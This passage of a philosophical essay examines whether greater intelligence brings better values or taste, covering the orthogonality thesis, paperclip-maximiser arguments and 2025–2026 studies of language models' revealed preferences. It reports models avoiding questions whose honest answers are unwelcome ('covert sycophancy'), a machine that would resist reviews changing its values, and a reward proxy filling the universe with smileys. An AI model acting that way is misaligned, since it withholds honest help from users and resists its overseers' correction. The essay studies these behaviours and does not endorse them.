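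If all three claims are true, Ada would do what morality requires, but morality may not require anything in particular of her free evenings, so she may still watch soaps. The reasons Parfit and Hurka could offer against an occasional soap were weak. The realist's argument applies much better to a machine about to turn people into paperclips.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related objection in 2021 to a common argument that AI threatens humanity. As Häggström presents it, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, while the second is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given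 goals. They ask why a machine that can work out everything else relevant to its plans would not also realise that it should reflect on its goals.

Häggström answers that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals and might sometimes do so. But it needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and it will normally use the goal it already has. It would therefore switch only in special cases, such as when a stronger machine offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips to do so. Müller and Cannon suggest that a machine built to win at the board game Go might realise that killing all humans "has negative utility", other things being equal. Häggström agrees that the machine can consider this sentence. But if "utility" means the number of games it wins, the sentence is false, and an intelligent machine avoids believing what is false. Ada can similarly consider whether soaps are a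 waste of an evening. If "a waste" means something that doesn't give her what she wants, she will conclude that they aren't.

This answers the charge that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence, because a machine can use even its understanding of ethics to pursue its own goal. But Häggström interprets words such as "better" in terms of that goal, which a realist won't accept, and he admits that part of his case is circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a clever paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, Häggström replied that a machine that switched for this reason had never really had paperclips as its final goal. His reply assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the critic doubts.

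Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the observation that a machine whose goals change over time might settle on almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, or always on the same one, as the Tall Order suggests. An intermediate possibility is that it settles on one of a limited number of goals. A love of soaps could be one of these, but nobody knows.

### Values that come with knowledge

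Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to real intelligence, but he argues from evolution and the limits of computers rather than from moral truth. When an animal bites into a bitter berry, the taste both signals that the berry may be poisonous and makes the animal spit it out. Evolution has given animals many such reactions, which combine knowledge with values. Together they pick out what is relevant in a world too complicated for any animal to consider in full.

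Heylighen argues that a machine with a single goal and no such reactions would run into the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and chess is very simple compared with running a factory. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of them, such as rust, earthquakes and nesting birds, and every way of dealing with each.

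Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn human values while learning from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. A model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production might suggest new materials, but it wouldn't suggest using human bodies. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He also thinks that they have no goals of their own and take them from users' requests. If Ada were a language model of this kind, she would watch soaps only because someone had asked her to.

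Heylighen argues persuasively that a mind needs shortcuts, but these needn't be separate values. Chess programs aim only at winning, and they beat the best human players without examining every possible game. They estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win. A cube maker could likewise learn that rust usually matters to its work and that nesting birds usually don't. Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas anything might matter in the real world. But the cube seller copes with the real world well enough to make cubes, and it isn't clear why her sense of what matters for making them would stop working in a mind that wanted cubes for their own sake.

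His argument has more bearing on which goals are likely. A machine that learns from human writing will probably start out with values much like ours, rather than an arbitrary goal. But this is no reason to expect refined taste. People have written an enormous amount about soap operas and celebrities, much of it as fans, so the machine may pick up the fans' tastes as well as the critics'.

### When the goal is to find what is good

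An agent can have a goal without knowing what would satisfy it. Suppose Ada's designer tells her to read good books, and by "good" means whatever Levinson's ideal critics would find rewarding. Ada doesn't know in advance which books those are, so better evidence can change what she reads even though her goal stays the same.

For example, suppose Ada thinks there is a 60% chance that a popular series is good and a 50% chance that a less popular novel is. A reviewer who condemns 20% of good books and 80% of bad ones condemns the series. By Bayes's theorem,

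P(good | condemned) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

Ada should now choose the novel. If she wanted soaps as such, and the same reviewer condemned a new soap she had thought 60% likely to be good, she should lose exactly as much confidence in its quality. But she would have no reason to change channels. She could still be wrong about when the soap was on or whether a programme was a soap, but learning that the soap was bad wouldn't correct a mistake in her choice.

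The reader looking for good books changes her choices without changing what she ultimately wants. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a machine that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it finds a proof, it acts differently, but it doesn't need a new utility function. Häggström's reply to Lindenfors is similar. A machine that gave up paperclips on learning that ecosystems were worthier must already have had a goal that depended on worth. It could have got that goal from its designer, but not from its intelligence alone.

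How the designer builds in this kind of learning affects whether the machine will want to keep learning. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic machine will want to stop if it learns what to value by replacing its utility function. If every review changed Ada's taste, she would have a reason to avoid reviews, because her later choices would serve her present taste less well. If her fixed goal were to read good books, and reviews changed only her beliefs about which books are good, she would have a reason to read more reviews.

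The two kinds of goal can be hard to tell apart from outside. Heylighen retells Yudkowsky's example of a machine that is supposed to make people happy, measures happiness by counting smiling faces, and ends up filling the universe with tiny smileys. Evidence can correct the machine if it wants happiness and mistakes smileys for a sign of it, but not if it wants the smileys themselves. Similarly, a machine that seems to be looking for good books may really want books with five-star ratings, and it would keep choosing them even after learning that the publisher had paid for the ratings.

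Ada can use evidence to find good books only if "good" has a definite meaning. If her designer meant well written, she can study what experienced critics admire. If the designer meant good for the reader, she has to find out how books affect people, and a clumsily written manual might count as better than a fine novel. If the designer never chose between these meanings, Ada could read every review and still not know which books to look for.

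## What language models choose when they are given a choice

Even if Ada's designer never decided what counts as a good book, Ada will still pick some books over others. Existing language models make choices of this kind, and several groups of researchers recorded them in 2025 and 2026. The researchers mostly offered the models questions to answer and jobs to do, and none offered soap operas to watch, so their results bear on Ada only indirectly.

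People often say they want one thing and choose another, and language models may do the same. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore made models carry out whatever they chose, rather than just asking for their preferences. It tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Making a model do what it chose

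In each trial, the model received two options, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then began the task it had picked. The options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, two Quora-style questions, or two professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. The researchers cut off the professional tasks early to save money, but they didn't tell the model this before it chose.

Economists use a similar method to get people to choose honestly. A volunteer who has to eat the snack she picks has a reason to pick the one she wants. The comparison with models is imperfect, because sorting 80 words is a burden only to someone who minds doing it, and whether models mind anything is part of what we want to find out. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another.

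They report the strength of these dispositions on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If option A scores d points more than option B, the model chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 64%, a lead of 400 to 91% and a lead of 600 to 97%.

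Many models also favour the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, favouring the first of two professional tasks by 257 to 1 when nothing else separated them. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately and removed it from the Elo scores.

### Dull work and creative work

Six tasks each came in two lengths, one with twice as many items as the other. Three of these tasks were dull: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms.

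A model that favored shorter output regardless of the task would choose the shorter version equally often for dull and creative tasks. Wang and colleagues estimated how often each model would choose the shorter version, averaged over different lengths, and subtracted the rate for creative tasks from the rate for dull ones. A model that chose the shorter version for 80% of dull tasks and 50% of creative ones would have a gap of 0.3.

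More capable models tended to have larger gaps. Among the nine models that always reason before they answer, the correlation between the gap and a published index of capability was r = 0.83. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could easily be chance in so small a group. The higher figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.96.

This looks like the boredom that Yudkowsky and Soares said a machine would lack by default, but it may instead be a learned tendency to avoid mistakes. The dull tasks have right answers, whereas a metaphor can be weak but not incorrect. The prompt also told the model not to show its working. A model that converts 99% of temperatures correctly has a 45% chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right (0.99⁸⁰), but only a 20% chance with a list of 160. So a model that had learned to avoid mistakes might choose the shorter list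 of temperatures and have no preference about how many metaphors to write. Adding a creative task with checkable answers, such as writing sentences of exactly twelve words, would help separate the two explanations.

Even if the models do avoid tedium itself, they avoid it in work they have to produce. That doesn't show they would dislike low-quality content, since plenty of people hate data entry and love formulaic television.

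### Which questions models answer

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues used 180 Quora questions in nine categories. Models tended to choose requests to explain a concept or fix a problem, and to avoid requests for product recommendations or ethical judgements. A model's favourite and least favourite categories were typically over 600 points apart. The models largely agreed, with a median correlation of 0.79 between any two models' rankings of the categories.

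They then had the models label a larger set of 514 questions for 15 features, and estimated how much each feature mattered with the others held constant. The table below shows averages across all 20 models, and its last column applies the Elo formula to those averages.

| Feature of the question | Compared with | Elo difference | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly obscene | Not obscene | −463 | 7% |
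| An honest answer would be very unwelcome | Little risk of this | −310 | 14% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | No risk | −120 | 33% |
| An answer could be very helpful | Could help little | +204 | 76% |

The aversion to obscenity is the strongest in the table, but it is weak evidence that intelligence brings better taste. Developers train models to avoid obscene material, so we would expect the aversion whether or not intelligence contributed to it. The estimate also rests on few questions, since 94% of the labels for this feature were "none".

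The aversion to telling people unwelcome truths is harder to admire. Suppose someone asks whether her first novel is good enough to publish, and it isn't. An honest answer could save her years, but a model with this aversion would rather answer someone else's question about photosynthesis. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing people by not answering them. A model that chose questions by the lasting benefit of its answers would often choose ones like hers.

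All 20 models also preferred well-written questions, favouring those they had labelled "good" or "excellent" over those they had labelled "poor". The preference remained when the researchers replaced each model's labels with the most common label among all the models for each question. The labels are rather subjective, since agreement about quality was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

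The models' preference for clear questions is the closest the experiment comes to craft, but it doesn't show that they have a taste for good writing. They were choosing what to answer, and a clear question is easier to answer well, so a model that cared only about giving good answers would also prefer clear questions. Ada surely prefers a well-stated problem to a muddled one at work, and that doesn't affect what she watches at home. To test for a taste in reading, someone would have to offer models a choice of texts to read with no task afterwards.

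### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues also let the models do as they liked, which is closer to how Ada spends her evenings. They first asked each model for 20 pieces of writing on any topic and in any style. Another language model labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 pieces "contemplative". The next most common label, "whimsical", applied to 19. The most common themes were memory, with 38 pieces, and attention, with 28, and many other pieces dealt with silence, stillness or the ordinary.

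These subjects are more respectable than the plots of Ada's soaps, but a collection in which five out of six pieces share a tone, and many share a theme, is formulaic in much the way the soaps are. The label describes only the tone, so a contemplative essay about silence may be good or bad.

The models' choices had less in common when the researchers told them they had free time and gave them a computer terminal and access to the web. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the weaker models got confused by the tools and soon quit. More capable models did more in each session and covered more topics, which could mean they had more interests or just that they could use the tools.

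To test whether models would choose such material over ordinary requests, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B read pieces of the free writing and write a Quora-style question that each might answer. An essay on fungi, for instance, became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers added 20 of these "leisure" questions to the 180 real ones, and the leisure questions scored highest with nearly every model, often by hundreds of points.

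So the models tend to choose questions that lead to the kind of thing they write unprompted. But a language model wrote these questions, while people wrote the others, and there is evidence that models favour model-written text.

### A shared taste in prose

In a 2025 study, Walter Laurito and colleagues collected descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five language models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

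In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the published data to test whether models favour their own writing. The results for each type of item form a grid of five writers by five choosers, with each model judging its own writing in the diagonal cells. For products, the diagonal cells average 0.788 and the others 0.775. Over all three types of item, the diagonal cells are higher by 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Żatuchin calculates that the data had a 97% chance of revealing a difference of 0.05 if there had been one. The models therefore seem to like model-written text in general, and GPT-4's more than most.

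Żatuchin discloses that the question is relevant to the company he runs, which measures how AI systems describe brands. If models share one taste, a single text can appeal to all of them. The counts he used are public, so anyone can check the result. A more serious limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

The models may have preferred model-written descriptions because they were clearer, so the preference isn't necessarily a taste for bad text. Familiarity may also explain it. Żatuchin cites work by Koki Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Cornell students likewise preferred the Impressionist paintings they were more likely to have seen before. If familiarity has the same effect on models, a model trained on many formulaic scripts might come to prefer them.

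The same taste may affect the choice of questions, but that is a guess. Llama was told to make its questions sound casual and messy, like real ones. But some of the appeal of the leisure questions could still come from Llama having written them, and we can't tell from the experiment how much. The test would have been fairer if Llama had also written questions in the other nine categories.

### Consistency and capability

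We can also ask whether these choices fit together, as the coherence conditions require. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Wang and colleagues report that the more capable models gave more coherent answers and had stronger preferences. But these were stated preferences, since choosing an outcome did not bring it about.

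Wang and colleagues looked for the same trend in choices that the models had to act on. They took sets of three questions and counted how often a model's choices formed a cycle. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67.

Part of this trend may not reflect the models' preferences. If a model flipped a coin for each pair, on average a quarter of its sets of three would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cyclic. A model that always picked the first option would produce cycles at the same rate, since the researchers randomised the order. Its choices are perfectly consistent when we describe them by position, but they look cyclic when we describe them by topic. How coherent the choices are depends on what we count as the same option, as with Broome's traveller.

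When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position habits, the correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. For professional tasks, a similar exclusion weakened it to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. They think the full results are more representative, because choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. Their view is reasonable if we want to know how models behave, but less so if we want to know whether models' tastes become more orderly as they become more capable.

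Even if the trend is entirely real, it isn't evidence for one taste over another, for the same reason that coherence was no basis for choosing between Ada and Bea.

### Do models act on what they say?

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with what they did in a small virtual world. They tested only models made by the AI company Anthropic, in four steps:

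1. They asked each model three open-ended questions about what it would like to discuss, 100 times each, and picked out its favourite topics.
2. They built four rooms with 20 letters in each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, another had coding problems, another had repetitive tasks and the last had criticism and belittling remarks.
3. They showed the model round all the rooms, with the first 25 words of every letter, so that it knew its options. Then it could go where it liked and read what it liked.
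4. They repeated the exercise with costs and rewards attached, so that following a preference could be expensive.

A viewer who keeps watching a programme after its price goes up gives us better evidence that she wants it than if she watched it for free. Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between what language models said and what they did, which were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the models' answers to a questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured anything about the models' welfare.

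What the model said may also have matched what it did partly because of the experiment's design. Whenever the model made a choice after the tour, its context included its own descriptions of the rooms and a record of its recent actions. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, so the model may have acted consistently because that was a plausible continuation of the text.

Some developers now study task preferences too. Anthropic reports them in the 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, which describe how the models behaved in testing. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards cover only Anthropic's own models and five dimensions: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves. We would learn little from a model's score on any of these about whether it prefers well-made things.

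### Preferences that don't work as incentives

People usually put more effort into getting what they want. If Ada says she would love to see the last episode of her soap but makes no more effort to finish work early for it than for a programme she dislikes, we may begin to doubt her.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a test of this kind on seven models. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of members of different species or adopting different policies. The resulting rankings were coherent and predicted about 94% of further choices. Then they asked each model to write an entry for a competition and told it that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models, which weren't told which outcome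 was at stake, judged which entry was better.

The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models therefore wrote about equally well for outcomes they had ranked high and outcomes they had ranked low. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
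| Told to make the greatest effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models could have written better, because telling them to try harder helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They also took the sponsor's promise into account, because they wrote worse when the money would go to something harmful. In *do llms have desires*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Ackerman uses the same result to answer a reader who suspected that the models knew the competition was fake. He adds that models that reasoned before answering seldom expressed this suspicion.

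Ackerman concludes that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume these models have no desires. That seems too general. The experiment shows that one set of preferences, about events in the wider world, didn't make models write better. It didn't test the task preferences that Wang and colleagues measured, and a model may regularly pick one question over another even if no reward would make it try harder. The rankings do guide a model's choices when it is asked to choose, so they count as preferences in the sense used here. A functionalist, who identifies preferences by everything they do, may reasonably say that the models have something less than human preferences.

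In the discussion below the summary, Ackerman also suggests that when models report how much they like a task, they may be predicting how well they will do it. If so, some of what Wang and colleagues found may reflect the models' confidence rather than their taste. For example, the models might choose to explain concepts because they explain them well.

### Choosing and liking

Ada's best defence is that she enjoys her soap operas. The same defence applies to a model that chooses contemplative questions only if the model gets something like enjoyment from them.

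Some researchers claim to have found states in models that work like pleasure and displeasure, whether or not the models are conscious. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) examines three of these studies. In one, Ren and colleagues showed each of 56 models pairs of conversations, laid out as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. They found that the answers were reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models.

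Williams argues that the methods of all three studies don't adequately distinguish pleasure from related things such as preferences, judgements of value and role-play. A model could answer Ren and colleagues' question without enjoying anything, by working out which conversation would have made a typical assistant happier, as a reader can say which chapter of a novel was happiest for the heroine. In another of the studies, Anthropic researchers found patterns inside a model that correspond to particular emotions and influence its behaviour. But they didn't find a separate set for the model's own character. The same patterns appeared when the model represented the emotions of the user or of people in a story.

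Williams claims only that important features of pleasure and displeasure remain untested in models, not that models feel nothing. So we can't yet tell whether a model that picks leisure questions is more like Ada or the viewer who turns on soaps without enjoying them.

### Where the preferences come from

Wang and colleagues think that many of the preferences they found are emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Developers want models that will do tedious work, and they have no obvious reason to teach a model to avoid tasks from real estate, which came last among the nine sectors.

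But training can produce a preference that nobody intended. People complain in writing about dull jobs far more often than they praise them, and a model trained on their writing may learn the same complaint. Further training then gives the model the character of a thoughtful, polite assistant, which might well write about memory and stillness when left alone. Wang and colleagues object that a helpful assistant wouldn't avoid tedium. They may be right, but the thoughtful people the character resembles often do avoid it. The researchers couldn't compare their models with versions that lacked the further training, so they can't say which stage of training produced the preferences.

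There is some direct evidence that a model's preferences depend on the character it is playing. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a pattern in the internal activity of Google's Gemma-3-27b that predicted the model's choices. When instructions gave the model a different persona and its choices changed, the same pattern still tracked them. Artificially strengthening the pattern also shifted the choices, but only weakly.

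Other preferences are also easy to change. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money between themselves and someone else. Most models favoured equal shares, but they kept more when the researchers hid the social side of the problem or altered the models' internal activity. Asking them to adopt a persona had less effect, so the importance of character may vary with the kind of choice.

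If a few lines of instruction can replace a model's preference, it is unclear which preference is the model's own. We could ask what the model would prefer after informed reflection, but we would first have to decide which of its characters should do the reflecting.

This also makes the trends with capability hard to interpret. The more capable models are mostly newer, and their developers probably trained them on different data and with different methods. When Wang and colleagues replaced the capability index with each model's release date, the correlation with cycles was −0.69, about the same as before. So we can't tell from these 20 models whether preferences change because models become more intelligent or because companies change how they train them.

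A better experiment could separate the two by training models of different sizes on the same text, giving them no further training as assistants, and offering them a choice between reading a soap script and a good play. If the larger models chose the play more often, we would learn that greater capability, together with that text, tends to produce a preference for plays. That wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible. It also wouldn't show that a large model that chose the soap script was making a mistake, just as the agreement of Mill's judges doesn't show that Ada is making one.
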